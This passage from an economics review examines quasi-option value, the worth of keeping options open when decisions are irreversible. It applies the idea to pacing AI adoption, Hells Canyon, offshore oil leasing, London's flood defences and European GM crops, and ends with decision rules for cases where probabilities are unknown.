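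The guarantee holds even if the regulator is ignorant about the firm, but to set the cap she still needs a probability that the technology is bad and a view of how evidence about it will reach her. She must also assume that scale never falls. Koh and Sanguanmoo explain that scaling up to learn is dangerous in their model because nobody can reverse it. If the firm could scale back after bad news, the regulator would no longer need to limit scale now to keep later choices open. She might still have to restrain the firm, because it weighs harms and gains differently than society does.

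### Waiting, piloting and deploying

Most firms can adopt AI, run a pilot, or leave it alone. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares these three options for a firm that cares only about its own profits. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI companies, describes the paper's figures as illustrative.

The firm's yearly surplus is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the best AI available. A firm that deploys now pays a sunk cost and starts earning, but its system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A firm that waits sees how far AI has improved and then deploys if that is profitable. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing, but it makes the firm more skilled at using AI before it faces that same later decision about whether to deploy.

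In one of Tewari's examples, AI quality is 1 today and will be 1.8 on average next period. Deployment costs 2, and a pilot costs 0.12 and raises the firm's skill from 0.8 to 1.2. If a system installed now captures a fifth of the improvement, deploying is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and piloting 0.117. If it captures four fifths, deploying is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. The pilot is better than waiting as long as it costs less than about 0.22, the average amount the extra skill adds to the value of the later decision.

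Faster progress can make a firm less willing to commit. If expected quality rises to 2.4 and an installed system still captures only a fifth of the improvement, deploying is worth 0.016, but piloting is worth 0.726. If quality becomes more uncertain but its average stays the same, waiting and piloting become more valuable, while the value of deploying doesn't change.

Tewari's pilot differs from the test well in that it adds a known amount of skill but does not reveal whether AI will suit the firm, a limitation that Tewari acknowledges. In the model, the firm receives news about AI's quality whatever it does. The model also leaves out harm to anyone outside the firm, so it shows when a company should pay for a trial but not when a trial would be good for society.

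| Model | What people learn | How they learn it | What they cannot undo | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether a disaster is coming | By waiting | Adoption, in some sectors | Adopt gradually, and slowly at first |
| Gans | Whether AI does more harm than good | By using it, or in a laboratory | All adoption or none, depending on the case | If only use teaches, usually adopt faster, especially if adoption is reversible |
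| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Whether the technology is good or bad | By scaling up and by waiting | Any increase in scale | Cap the rate of scaling and adjust the cap to new evidence |
| Tewari | How good AI becomes, and how to use it | By waiting for the first, by piloting or deploying for the second | The cost of deployment | Pilot first if the skill gained is worth more than the pilot costs |

### Delay and reversibility

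In Arrow and Fisher's model, postponing development is the only way to keep the choice open, so an argument for reversibility is also an argument for delay. When knowledge depends on acting, reversibility no longer implies delay. A planner who leaves the oil field alone keeps every option but never learns which one to use. She can get that information and still keep her options by drilling a well that can be filled in later.

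Let $G$ be the gain from learning the truth while the whole decision is still open, and let $s(x)$ be the chance that a trial of size $x$ reveals it. Learning then adds

$$G\,s(x)\ \text{ if the trial is reversible},\qquad G\,s(x)(1-x)\ \text{ if it is not},$$

and nothing if she waits. This covers both earlier examples. In Freeman's case $s(x)$ is 1 for any trial at all, and in Gans's it equals $x$.

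The difference between the two expressions is $G\,s(x)\,x$, which is small for a small trial. Society does not need a pilot in one office to be reversible, because if the pilot is a mistake, society can still choose differently almost everywhere else. Reversibility is most valuable when a trial has to be large. It can then justify acting at once, as in the 45 percent row of the table for Gans's model, where the planner should adopt AI fully if she can withdraw it and not at all if she can't.

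Waiting to learn is attractive when information arrives even without adoption and adoption is hard to undo, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The case for it weakens or disappears if either condition fails. A planner may still have other reasons to wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention that going slowly also gives society time to reduce the harm through laws or safety research.

Withdrawing the technology is not always enough to make a trial reversible. In Gans's reversible case, the damage stops as soon as the planner gives up AI. Suppose instead that some of the net loss of 20 a period continues after she withdraws it. When the chance of harm is 45 percent, the full trial is worth 2, and its value falls by 0.9 for each tenth of the loss that persists. If more than about 22 percent persists, she should not run the trial.

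She also needs an alternative to go back to. Gans worries that by the time a harm emerges, developers may have taken one design of AI so far that no alternative is ready, and suggests public funding for designs the market neglects. Somebody also has to decide to stop, and Tewari advises firms to settle in advance which results would lead them to deploy and which would lead them to abandon the pilot. The models do not show whether people can in practice take work back from AI systems.

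### Effects that appear only at full scale

The argument for trials is weakest for structural effects. An insurer that lets a model settle its claims can learn within a year how accurate the model is, but not what happens once the whole industry has stopped training claims assessors, because it can still hire assessors its competitors have trained.

In the extreme case, $s(x)$ is 0 for every trial short of full adoption and 1 at full adoption. If adoption is irreversible, learning then adds nothing at any scale, because a smaller trial reveals nothing and full adoption leaves nothing to decide. The planner also learns nothing by waiting, so she has to choose based on her existing beliefs, and neither Arrow and Fisher's argument nor Gans's helps her. If adoption is reversible, a full-scale trial still adds the whole of $G$. Reversibility therefore matters more for these effects than for any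 others, although a full-scale trial may also be the hardest kind to reverse.

Small trials can mislead, because people may take the absence of harm as good news. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 35 percent chance of harm and adopts AI at half scale. No harm appears. If detection were proportional to scale, as Gans assumes, she should lower her estimate to 21 percent and expect to gain 3.6 a period from full adoption. But if the harm shows only at full scale, she has learned nothing from the trial. Her estimate should stay at 35 percent, and she should expect to lose 0.5 a period from full adoption.

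Laboratory studies share this weakness because, as Gans notes, they can detect the direct effects of AI but not its equilibrium effects, which emerge once people have adjusted their behaviour to it. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in the short term but affect behaviour more broadly once it is in use. He also describes the opposite error, in which an early study might lead a regulator to hold back something useful. In education, for example, generative AI could make assessment harder and demotivate students at first but later provide personalised teaching. He concludes that in such cases it can be better to adopt quickly and correct problems as they appear. That follows if people can correct them, but a society that has lost its claims assessors would need years to train new ones.

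Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, and that neither a brief large-scale trial nor a long small-scale one would reveal. A shortage of assessors, for example, might not show until the present ones retire, and a trial that lasted long enough to reveal the shortage would also cause it.

Some trials are larger than a single firm but smaller than the whole economy, and cover a complete system. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that adopting a technology in a few sectors first might serve as an experiment. If all the insurers in one small country handed their claims to AI, regulators could see what happened to training and prices across a whole market. They would still miss any effect that crosses the border, and insurers who could recruit assessors from abroad might not notice a shortage at home.

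Other countries could learn from that experiment by waiting for its results, and if adoption is hard to undo, Arrow and Fisher's reason for holding back would apply again. But if every country waited for another to go first, none would learn anything.

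## Quasi-option value in environmental policy

Governments had to choose whether to wait, test or commit long before anyone applied these models to AI. Some of the best-documented cases concern a dam, offshore oil, flood defences and genetically modified crops.

### Hells Canyon

The Snake River runs through Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America. The canyon's narrow, steep walls and the volume of water make it an exceptionally good site for hydroelectric power. Around 1970 the Federal Power Commission was considering whether to license the High Mountain Sheep dam there. Krutilla testified at the hearings, and *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) sets out the analysis.

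Flooding Hells Canyon for a dam would have been irreversible. Nobody knew what the undisturbed canyon was worth, so Krutilla and Cicchetti asked how large the benefits of preserving it would have to be in the first year for preservation to be worth as much as the dam overall.

They first estimated the dam's benefit, which was the money it would save compared with the cheapest alternative, a thermal power station. But thermal power had been getting cheaper by about 4.5 percent a year for two decades, while a dam keeps the technology of the year in which it was built. Allowing for future progress lowered the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 10 percent but cut its net benefits by about half, because the dam had been only slightly cheaper than the alternative to begin with. At a discount rate of 9 percent, the dam was worth $13.8 million.

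The canyon's benefits would grow instead. Krutilla and Cicchetti assumed that demand for visits would rise by 10 percent a year at first and slow to the rate of population growth over 50 years. They assumed that the value of a visit would rise by 5 percent a year, and that the canyon would be full after 20 years. On these assumptions, each dollar of benefit in the first year stood for a stream of benefits worth $172.35. The canyon therefore had to provide

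$$\frac{\$13{,}809{,}000}{172.35}\approx\$80{,}122$$

in its first year to be worth as much as the dam. They then estimated what it would actually provide, using visitor surveys by the fish and game departments of Oregon and Idaho.

| Use of the canyon | Visitor days | Value per day | Benefit in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside recreation | 84,000 | $5 | $420,000 |
| Big game hunting | 7,000 | $25 | $175,000 |
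| Bird hunting | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Better quality of other hunting nearby | 29,000 | $10 | $290,000 |
| Total | | | $895,000 |

The estimate was eleven times the amount required. A conventional study would have compared it with the dam's average yearly benefit of $2.9 million, which was about three times as large, and would have favored the dam. Krutilla and Cicchetti also tried 27 combinations of discount rates and growth rates, and the highest amount required was $147,422, a sixth of the estimate.

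The values per day are a weak point, because they came from what people paid for fishing and hunting elsewhere and not from a study of demand for the canyon. Fisher and colleagues, who used the same figures, thought them conservative. The result depends even more on growth. If the canyon had yielded a constant $895,000 a year for ever, it would have been worth about $9.9 million at a 9 percent discount rate, less than the dam. Steady growth of roughly 2.5 percent a year would have made it worth more than the dam.

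This is Krutilla's argument about rising scarcity, not an estimate of quasi-option value. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed the option value of the canyon's rare geology and wildlife under "unevaluated losses". They did not estimate it because the benefits they could measure were already sufficient. Fisher and colleagues also left the effect of uncertainty out of their paper, although they mentioned preliminary findings that it might further weaken the case for development.

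They did see that a decision not to build could be revised if, for example, energy costs stopped falling. Energy prices rose steeply after the 1973 oil embargo. Congress nevertheless made the canyon a national recreation area in 1975 and prohibited dams on that stretch of the river. A later Congress could repeal the law, so the country still has the option to build.

### Selling the right to drill

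The US Department of the Interior sells oil companies leases to drill in federal waters. It must first draw up a five-year programme of lease sales. It then holds the sales and later reviews each company's plans for exploration and for development.

Critics argued that Interior treated each programme as a choice between leasing now and never leasing. Livermore wrote in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* (2013) that ignoring the option to wait leads to drilling too early and to environmental damage that society would be better off without. *The BP Gulf Coast Oil Spill* (2012) estimated that the public could lose hundreds of billions of dollars, and added that waiting is worth more for newer and riskier techniques, such as the deepwater drilling that led to the 2010 spill.

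When the government sells an oil lease, the option to wait passes to the company. The company may still delay drilling if oil is cheap, as it should under the theory of investment, but it has less reason to wait for better knowledge about damage that other people would suffer. On this argument, the government should count the lost option as a cost of the sale. The government can still object to a plan that would cause serious harm, but it makes the main decisions about when and where to lease earlier, at the programme stage.

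The Center for Sustainable Economy, a non-profit in Oregon, took this argument to the federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the programme for 2012 to 2017, which scheduled twelve lease sales in the Gulf of Mexico and three off Alaska. Livermore argued its case. The law required Interior to consider the timing of leases, and earlier rulings required it to quantify costs where it could. The Center said these costs included the value of the information lost by not waiting.

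Interior had already quantified some of the costs of not leasing. If the oil and gas stayed under the sea, Americans would mostly replace them with onshore gas and imported oil. Onshore wells pollute the air closer to where people live, and tankers spill oil near the coast. For every area it considered, Interior concluded that the environmental and social costs of these substitutes were at least as high as those of drilling offshore. It therefore had figures for the harm done by waiting, but it had described what it might learn by waiting only in words.

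In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), Judge Pillard wrote for the D.C. Circuit that drilling becomes cheaper and safer with time and that people come to understand the damage from fossil fuels better, so delay has a "tangible present economic benefit". But the court ruled that Interior did not have to quantify that benefit. Doing so would have required Interior to predict progress in drilling, shipping, oceanography and alternative energy, and to estimate both harms and benefits that nobody yet knew about and the chance that other developments would offset them. The court cited Livermore's own article on the "substantial amount of data" this would take. The Center had found no established method of quantifying the benefit for offshore oil, and it conceded that Interior had never tried to.

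The court called its ruling narrow. An agency may not replace a well-established quantitative method with a verbal assessment whenever convenient, and if a method for this problem had been in common use, Interior might have had to follow it. In The Conversation's *Offshore drilling*, Livermore wrote that the decision rejected the "now-or-never fallacy" even though it let the programme stand. That is a fair description of the reasoning, but in practice an agency could meet the standard by discussing delay in words.

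In the same ruling, the court dismissed the Center's claims under the law on environmental review as premature, because Interior had sold no leases and so had made no irreversible commitment. BOEM's *2024–2029 National OCS Oil and Gas Leasing Proposed Final Program* (2023), from the bureau that runs the sales, notes that the Secretary may delay or drop a scheduled sale after the programme is approved. If the sale of leases is the irreversible step, most of the value of waiting is at stake when Interior decides whether to hold each sale.

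The verbal assessment did affect one decision. Interior put the sales in the Chukchi and Beaufort Seas, off northern Alaska, late in the programme so that it could gather more information. In 2015 Shell, which held older leases in the Chukchi Sea, drilled a well there, found too little oil and gas, and left. Interior cancelled both sales that October, citing market conditions and low industry interest. Waiting had kept Interior's options open, but some of the most useful information came from Shell's drilling.

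BOEM has since calculated option values for uncertainty about prices, for which there are long records, but not for uncertainty about environmental damage. It works out a "hurdle price" for each area, which is the oil price below which delay would be worth more than immediate exploration of the largest field likely to be there.

Congress has now removed much of the choice about timing. A law of July 2025 requires at least 30 further sales in the Gulf by 2040, including at least two a year from 2026 to 2039, according to *Healthy Gulf v. United States Department of the Interior* (2025), the D.C. Circuit decision that upheld the programme for 2024 to 2029. In November 2025 BOEM proposed a new programme with 34 sales in five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Five-Year Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program*. Interior can still learn between required Gulf sales, but it cannot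 respond to bad news by holding fewer than the law requires, so only Congress has the option to wait on those sales.

### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier has protected London from tidal floods since 1982. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, set out how it would choose future defences in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012. The right defences depend on how far the sea rises. The plan assumed a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but the agency also tested it against an extreme rise in water levels of 2.7 metres.

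A huge new barrier would be a waste if the sea rose slowly, and it could not be resold, but a modest one might prove too small. The agency therefore divided the work into stages. It would maintain and improve the existing defences until the mid-2030s, raise or renew many of them over the following 15 years, and only then carry out a larger scheme, such as improving the barrier on the present site or building a new one downstream. It also asked local authorities to keep land free for future defences, because houses built beside a river wall can make it impossible to raise the wall later.

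Suppose the choice is about a single wall, and the sea has a 30 percent chance of rising fast. The figures below are invented present values in millions.

| Choice now | Cost now | Further cost if the sea rises fast | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Low wall on foundations that could carry a high one | 60 | 40 | 72 |
| Ordinary low wall | 50 | 80 | 74 |

The stronger foundations cost 10 more and save 40 if the sea rises fast, so they are worth having if the chance of a fast rise is above 25 percent. The low wall, with or without them, is better than the high one here, but only if engineers learn that the sea is rising fast while there is still time to build.

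London's first barrier opened 29 years after the North Sea flood of 1953 prompted the government to consider one, so the plan sets decision points decades before the agency expects to need new defences. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and the amount of building on the flood plain, and reviews the whole plan about every ten years. If an indicator changes faster than expected, the agency can make the decisions earlier.

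It did so in 2023, and the updated plan requires higher defences upstream of the barrier by 2050, 15 years earlier than before. The agency must choose the long-term replacement or upgrade of the barrier by 2040 and have it working by 2070. Keeping the decision open led to earlier construction in this case because the agency also treated waiting too long as an irreversible mistake.

The plan does not appear to give a separate figure for the value of waiting. The agency could estimate the cost of each route under a given rise in sea level. To calculate the value of flexibility, it would also have needed the probability of each rise, and the climate scientists who devised the extreme scenario declined to give it a probability. In the example of the wall, an engineer without a probability can say that stronger foundations will make a high wall cheaper later, but not whether they are worth the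 extra 10.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998. The delay would deny farmers the profits from the new crops but give regulators time to learn. The economist Justus Wesseler treated approval as an irreversible investment, because insects might disappear from the fields and modified genes could spread to wild plants. The OECD chapter cites his 2000 work as one of the few environmental applications of quasi-option value.

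Like Krutilla and Cicchetti, Wesseler and his colleagues calculated a threshold instead of the environmental value itself. Let $W$ be the present value of the reversible benefits of a crop, mainly profits that would end if farmers stopped growing it. Let $R$ be its irreversible benefits, such as lasting damage avoided by using less herbicide. The largest irreversible cost that would still justify immediate release is

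$$I^*=R+\frac{k-1}{k}\,W,$$

where $k$ comes from the investment formula of McDonald and Siegel. They call $I^*$ the maximum incremental social tolerable irreversible cost. Under the ordinary now-or-never rule it would be $R+W$, so the prospect of learning lowers the tolerable cost by $W/k$. If $k$ is 2 and there are no irreversible benefits, a crop that would bring in 100 should go ahead now only if its irreversible costs are below 50.

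In *Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet* (2004), Demont, Wesseler and Tollens applied quasi-option value to herbicide-tolerant sugar beet. They estimated that Europe was giving up about €169 million a year by banning the crop, but found that the ban was still justified if the average household valued the possible irreversible costs at about €1 a year or more.

This turns a vague dispute about biodiversity into a question a survey could try to answer. But Demont and colleagues did not measure what households would pay, and €1 is small enough for either side to cite as support. The learning in their model is also narrower than the public argument suggested. The random quantity is the profit from the crop, whose volatility they could estimate from past farm returns. A regulator who waits in this model learns whether the beet will be profitable, but nothing more about its effect on insects.

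From 1999, Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations tested how genetically modified crops affected weeds and insects by splitting fields between modified and conventional varieties. The researchers reported in 2003 that fields of modified beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects than conventional fields, while fields of modified maize had more of both. Britain ran these small trials, the kind Freeman's argument favours, without approving the crops for general use.

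The European Union began approving genetically modified products again in 2004. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the moratorium on approvals had caused undue delay, which showed that waiting could also have legal consequences. Farmers in the Union have never grown modified sugar beet commercially. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban growing modified crops in their territory.

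### Official guidance

British and American officials have instructions that cover the option to wait, although neither government requires them to calculate it for every irreversible project.

The UK Treasury's Green Book tells departments how to appraise spending and policies. The 2022 edition recommends real options analysis for dealing with uncertainty where a department can adjust a project as it learns more. Separate guidance on climate change, first published in 2009, applies the method to flood defences. Officials can apply it by drawing a decision tree that shows what they would do after each possible piece of news. If they work through the tree properly, the result already includes the value of learning.

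The OECD chapter similarly advises analysts to ask whether the chance to wait and learn would change the decision, which it considers a more sensible question than how large the quasi-option value is.

American agencies use Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003. If delay would reduce uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, the circular allows an agency to count the benefit of delay as a cost of acting immediately. The agency must also examine any harm that delay would do to health, safety or the environment. The circular's example of an irreversible cost is a sunk investment. New regulations often require companies to buy equipment they cannot resell, so this passage can support postponing environmental protection as well as postponing a dam.

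The office revised the circular in November 2023. The best-known change replaced the standard discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with 2 percent. A lower rate raises the present value of learning, because its benefits come later. A quasi-option value of 20 that accrues in ten years is worth 16.4 today at 2 percent and 10.2 at 7 percent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

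### Sunstein's precautionary principle

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed turning the economics into a legal principle, the "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle". Under this principle, when an activity threatens irreversible harm and regulators expect to learn more, society should be willing to pay extra now to keep its options open. Sunstein later ran the White House office that reviews regulations under Circular A-4, from 2009 to 2012.

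He contrasts this with broader versions of the precautionary principle, which call for action against a possible harm even if nobody has proved that it will occur. His main objection is that every course of action creates some risk, so these versions forbid all of them, including the one they recommend, and give no guidance. For example, banning modified crops because they might harm wildlife may deprive people of cheaper or more nutritious food, and closing nuclear power stations may lead people to burn more coal.

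Sunstein thinks people find the broad principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, fear losses more than they value equal gains, and tend to trust whatever seems natural. A regulator with these habits will notice the risk from the new crop but overlook the risk of doing without it.

Sunstein's narrower principle faces a version of the same problem, as he recognises, because precautions can be irreversible too. Theoretical models of climate policy had already shown this. He therefore wants regulators to compare the size and likelihood of the irreversible losses. That makes his principle more defensible than a simple preference for caution, but harder to apply. A safe minimum standard, which protects a species unless the cost is unacceptable, requires less calculation.

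Sunstein also distinguishes several meanings of "irreversible". Every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only forwards, but that sense is too broad to guide regulation. Economists mean the loss of an option that later knowledge might make valuable. Many people who object to the loss of a species or an ancient forest mean that it is unique and that money cannot make up for it. That objection would remain even if scientists already knew everything about the forest, so quasi-option value cannot account for it. Sunstein treats it as a separate reason for precaution. A regulator who wants to use both reasons should state them separately, or the public will not know whether new evidence could change the decision.

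### Measuring the value

None of the responsible agencies in the four cases published a quasi-option value for the environment it was trying to protect. Interior and the Environment Agency used the idea as a reason to postpone particular decisions. For the canyon and the sugar beet, economists calculated how large an unknown value would have to be, and only the sugar beet calculation allowed for learning.

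According to the OECD chapter, only a handful of studies have tried to estimate quasi-option value. In one of them, Bulte and colleagues (2002) studied the conversion of Costa Rican forest to farmland and found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified keeping more of it. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than how they valued the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast they expected those benefits to rise. The chapter reports that earlier work by Albers and colleagues suggests the same, but that there is too little evidence for a general conclusion. Hells Canyon fits this pattern, since the assumed growth in demand decided the result.

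Surveys have produced much larger figures. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, either at once or after a further year in which they could learn what the improvement was worth to them. The compensation they implicitly wanted for giving up the chance to learn was more than 75 percent of what they would pay on average for cleaner water. That is high for a delay of one year, and the sample was only 158 people. The figure also measures the value of delaying an environmental improvement, so an official who relied on it would have a reason to leave the lake dirty for longer. A Sardinian survey by Strazzera and colleagues (2010) also found that people value the chance to learn. When told that more could be learned about a coastal wetland, they would pay more for cautious improvement plans that avoided irreversible steps in the meantime.

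These figures measure something different from the planner's 20 in the two-period model. The planner knew the possible values of the land and the chance of each, while the people in Iowa were judging how much they might learn, and their answers may include a general dislike of being hurried.

An agency that cannot estimate the value of waiting can still work out how large it would have to be to justify delay. It can use Bernanke's rule for investment, which weighs expected regret against the cost of delay. Suppose that postponing a lease sale for five years would cost the public $50 million, and that the worst plausible news would make the government regret the sale by $1 billion, both in present values. Interior should wait if it thinks the chance of such news within five years is above 5 percent. Its officials would still have to judge whether the chance is that high, but they would not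 need a full forecast of the oil industry.

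## Choosing when effects cannot be forecast

Interior's officials did not need a full forecast of the oil industry, but they still had to judge the chance of bad news. When a decision involves something new, sometimes nobody can judge how likely the outcomes are, or even what they could be.

### Sign and size

In the two-period land model, quasi-option value is never negative, whatever the probabilities. Its size is another matter. Suppose developed land will be worth 60 next period, and preserved land will be worth either $50+s$ or $50-s$, with equal chances. Then

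$$\text{QOV}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s\le 10\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-10}{2} & \text{if } s>10.\end{cases}$$

If $s$ is 10 or less, preserved land is worth at most 60 even in the best case, so the planner will develop it whatever she learns, and the quasi-option value is 0. If $s$ is 30, the quasi-option value is 10. If $s$ is 50, as in the original example where preserved land was worth 0 or 100, it is 20. Preserved land is worth 50 on average in every case, so a planner who knows only the average cannot tell whether the option to learn is worth nothing or a lot. She also needs to forecast how far the true value might lie from her best guess.

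Assuming equal chances is also a forecast. If preserved land will be worth 0 or 100 and the chance of 100 is $q$, developing must earn $40q$ extra today to be the better choice. If she doesn't know $q$, she can say only that this reversibility premium lies between 0 and 40. She can still approve any project that earns more than 40 extra today. But if she doesn't know that 100 is the most the land could be worth, she has no upper limit on the premium either.

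When she is unsure whether a change is irreversible, she can likewise tell which way to adjust but not by how much. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, shows that she should develop no more than if she were sure she could undo the change, and no less than if she were sure she couldn't. If those amounts are, for example, 80 and 50 acres, the right amount is between them whatever the probability of irreversibility, but she needs that probability to choose an exact figure.

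A decision-maker cannot tell whether quasi-option value is positive or negative without knowing what kind of problem she faces. Suppose that developing an acre now will cause society a loss of either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and that she can restore the acre later for 60. If she learns nothing before deciding whether to restore it, restoration is not worthwhile and the expected loss is 50. If she learns the loss first, she restores the acre only in the bad case, and the expected loss is 30. The prospect of learning therefore reduces the expected loss from developing by 20, which favours developing now. Mäler finds that when restoration costs a fixed amount per unit, better information can either raise or lower the best amount of early development.

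### Choosing between menus

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) shows how to describe the value of flexibility without listing the possible futures in advance. Kreps considers someone who chooses a set of options now and will later pick one from it.

Imagine booking a restaurant for a dinner several months away. One restaurant serves only fish, another only steak, and a third serves both. A diner who knew she would want fish would be just as happy with the fish restaurant as with the third. If she prefers the third to each of the others, she must think her taste could go either way. Kreps assumes that a larger menu is always at least as good as a smaller one contained in it. Under mild further conditions, he proves that the diner ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu $x$ at

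$$V(x)=\sum_{s}\max_{b\in x}U(b,s),$$

where $U(b,s)$ is how much she would enjoy dish $b$ if her taste turned out to be $s$. Like the planner who expects to learn, she picks the best dish for each possible taste and then adds up the results. But Kreps does not supply the list of tastes. He infers it from her ranking of the menus.

In 1992 Kreps suggested that his theorem could also describe people facing unforeseen contingencies. Someone who can't say what might happen may still want to keep her options open, and the theorem applies to her too. In the land model, preserving the land offers the menu "keep or develop", while developing it offers only "develop". If the two choices are otherwise equal, she should preserve the land, and she only needs to know that she could still develop it later.

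But the diner's ranking of menus doesn't determine how much flexibility is worth. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives an example with three options, presented here as dishes. The diner always prefers a longer menu and doesn't care which dishes are on it. Two quite different lists of future tastes fit this ranking.

| | List A: taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | List B: taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 |
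|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

On list A, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. On list B, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. The second dish therefore adds as much value as the third on list A and twice as much as the third on list B, although the diner would choose the same menus in both cases.

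Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by also asking her to rank menus that contain lotteries, such as a coin toss between fish and steak. If her later choices among lotteries follow the rules of expected utility, only one list of tastes fits her rankings. But this requires much more of her, because someone who cannot imagine what might happen would have to say how she feels about coin tosses between the possible consequences.

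It is also unclear whether such a person has failed to foresee anything. Kreps's formula replaces a list of events with a list of possible payoffs, and Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether she is aware of that list. A person who values flexibility may still have overlooked something, and Ahn and Sarver characterise when she completely overlooks some of the tastes she will turn out to have.

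The main objection is to the assumption that having more options is never worse. Dekel and colleagues drop this assumption for most of their analysis because people sometimes have good reason to commit themselves. A dieter may prefer a restaurant with no desserts. A government may deter speculators from buying the land around a park by promising never to build on it.

### When the probabilities are ambiguous

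People can often list the possible outcomes of a choice but have no single set of probabilities for them. Economists call this ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and reserve "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) studies a firm that considers a range of probabilities plausible and judges each action by the least favorable of them.

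Their simplest example is similar to the widget factory, which costs 800 and whose widgets will sell for either 150 or 50 from next year. The table shows their method applied to the factory.

| What the firm believes | Value of building now | Value of waiting | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 or 50, even odds | 300 | 386 | 86 |
| More risk: 160 or 40, even odds | 300 | 436 | 136 |
| Ambiguity: 150 or 50, with a 30 to 70 percent chance of 150 | 100 | 232 | 132 |

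Greater risk and greater ambiguity strengthen the case for waiting. Greater risk makes the investment opportunity more valuable, because a firm that waits can profit from a higher price and avoid a lower one. Greater ambiguity reduces the opportunity's value, because the firm now counts on only a 30 percent chance of the high price, but it reduces the value of building now even more, because a firm that has already built cannot avoid the low price.

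Nishimura and Ozaki find the same in a model where profits change continuously, as in the threshold formula for investment. Suppose the interest rate is 4 percent, volatility is 20 percent and the firm expects no growth. Without ambiguity, it should invest when the project is worth twice its cost, which means yearly profits of 8 percent of the cost. If it also takes seriously the possibility that profits will shrink by 2 percent a year, it should invest when the project is worth 1.58 times its cost. Because the firm now values the project pessimistically, reaching this lower multiple takes higher yearly profits, about 9.5 percent of the cost. *A Knightian irreversible investment problem* (Ferrari, Li and Riedel, 2022) extends the worst-case approach to a more general setting.

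Greater ambiguity can also favour committing sooner rather than keeping options open. Nishimura and Ozaki contrast the firm with a job seeker, who accepts an offer sooner when ambiguity is greater. She does so because accepting lets her escape the uncertainty, whereas a firm that invests exposes itself to it.

The planner with the wild land is more like the job seeker. Deeper ignorance about the land's value makes her readier to develop it. Developed land is worth 60 for certain, while preserved land may be worth 0 or 100. If she thinks the chance of 100 is somewhere between 30 and 70 percent and plans for the worst, she values preserving at 72 instead of 80. Developing now then needs to earn only 12 extra today instead of 20. If she cannot rule out that the chance of 100 is zero, any extra gain is enough to justify developing now.

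This method requires the possible payoffs and a range of probabilities. It selects the action with the best worst-case average, which may or may not be the reversible one. Its main weakness is that the choice depends on the most pessimistic probability in the range, and somebody has to decide where the range ends. The speed limit for new technology had a similar limitation, since the regulator had to supply a probability of harm.

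### Regret and the safe minimum standard

Minimax regret requires a list of outcomes but no probabilities. The planner's regret for an option under a given outcome is how much worse off it leaves her than the best option for that outcome. She picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If developing her land earns an extra $e$ today, and $e$ is less than 40, her regrets are as follows.

| Choice now | If preserved land is worth 0 | If preserved land is worth 100 |
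|---|---|---|
| Develop | 0 | $40-e$ |
| Preserve, learn, then choose | $e$ | 0 |

Under minimax regret, she should preserve the land if $e$ is below 20. She would use the same threshold if she thought the odds were even, so by following the rule she in effect assumes a 50 percent chance of 100. If the true chance were only 1 percent, developing would need to earn just 0.4 extra today to be the better choice, but the threshold under minimax regret would still be 20.

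The rule's result also depends on which land values and options are listed. If someone suggests that the land might be worth 1,000, the required gain rises from 20 to 470, even if that value is far-fetched. Adding an option that the planner rejects can also change her choice. Suppose $e$ is 15, so she preserves the land. Someone then proposes a mine that would be worth 110 in total if the wild land is worthless and nothing otherwise. She rejects the mine because its largest possible regret is the highest of the three options. But adding it raises the regret from preserving worthless land to 50, while the largest regret from developing is only 35, so she now develops.

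The safe minimum standard does not require an estimate of what the land or species is worth. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an economist at Berkeley, introduced it in his 1952 book on resource conservation. He argued that society should not let a living resource decline to the point where recovery is no longer economically possible. For an animal, this might mean keeping a certain number of breeding pairs and enough habitat for them. In 1978, Richard Bishop developed the version that economists usually discuss, in which society meets the standard unless the cost is unacceptably high.

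To apply the standard, officials need to know roughly where the point of no return lies and what it would cost to keep a population above it. Neither is easy to establish, but biologists can study a population's chances of recovery without knowing whether anyone will ever find a medical use for the species. The standard also shifts the burden of proof from a species' defenders, who have to show that it is valuable under an ordinary cost-benefit test, to opponents of protection, who have to show that saving it costs too much.

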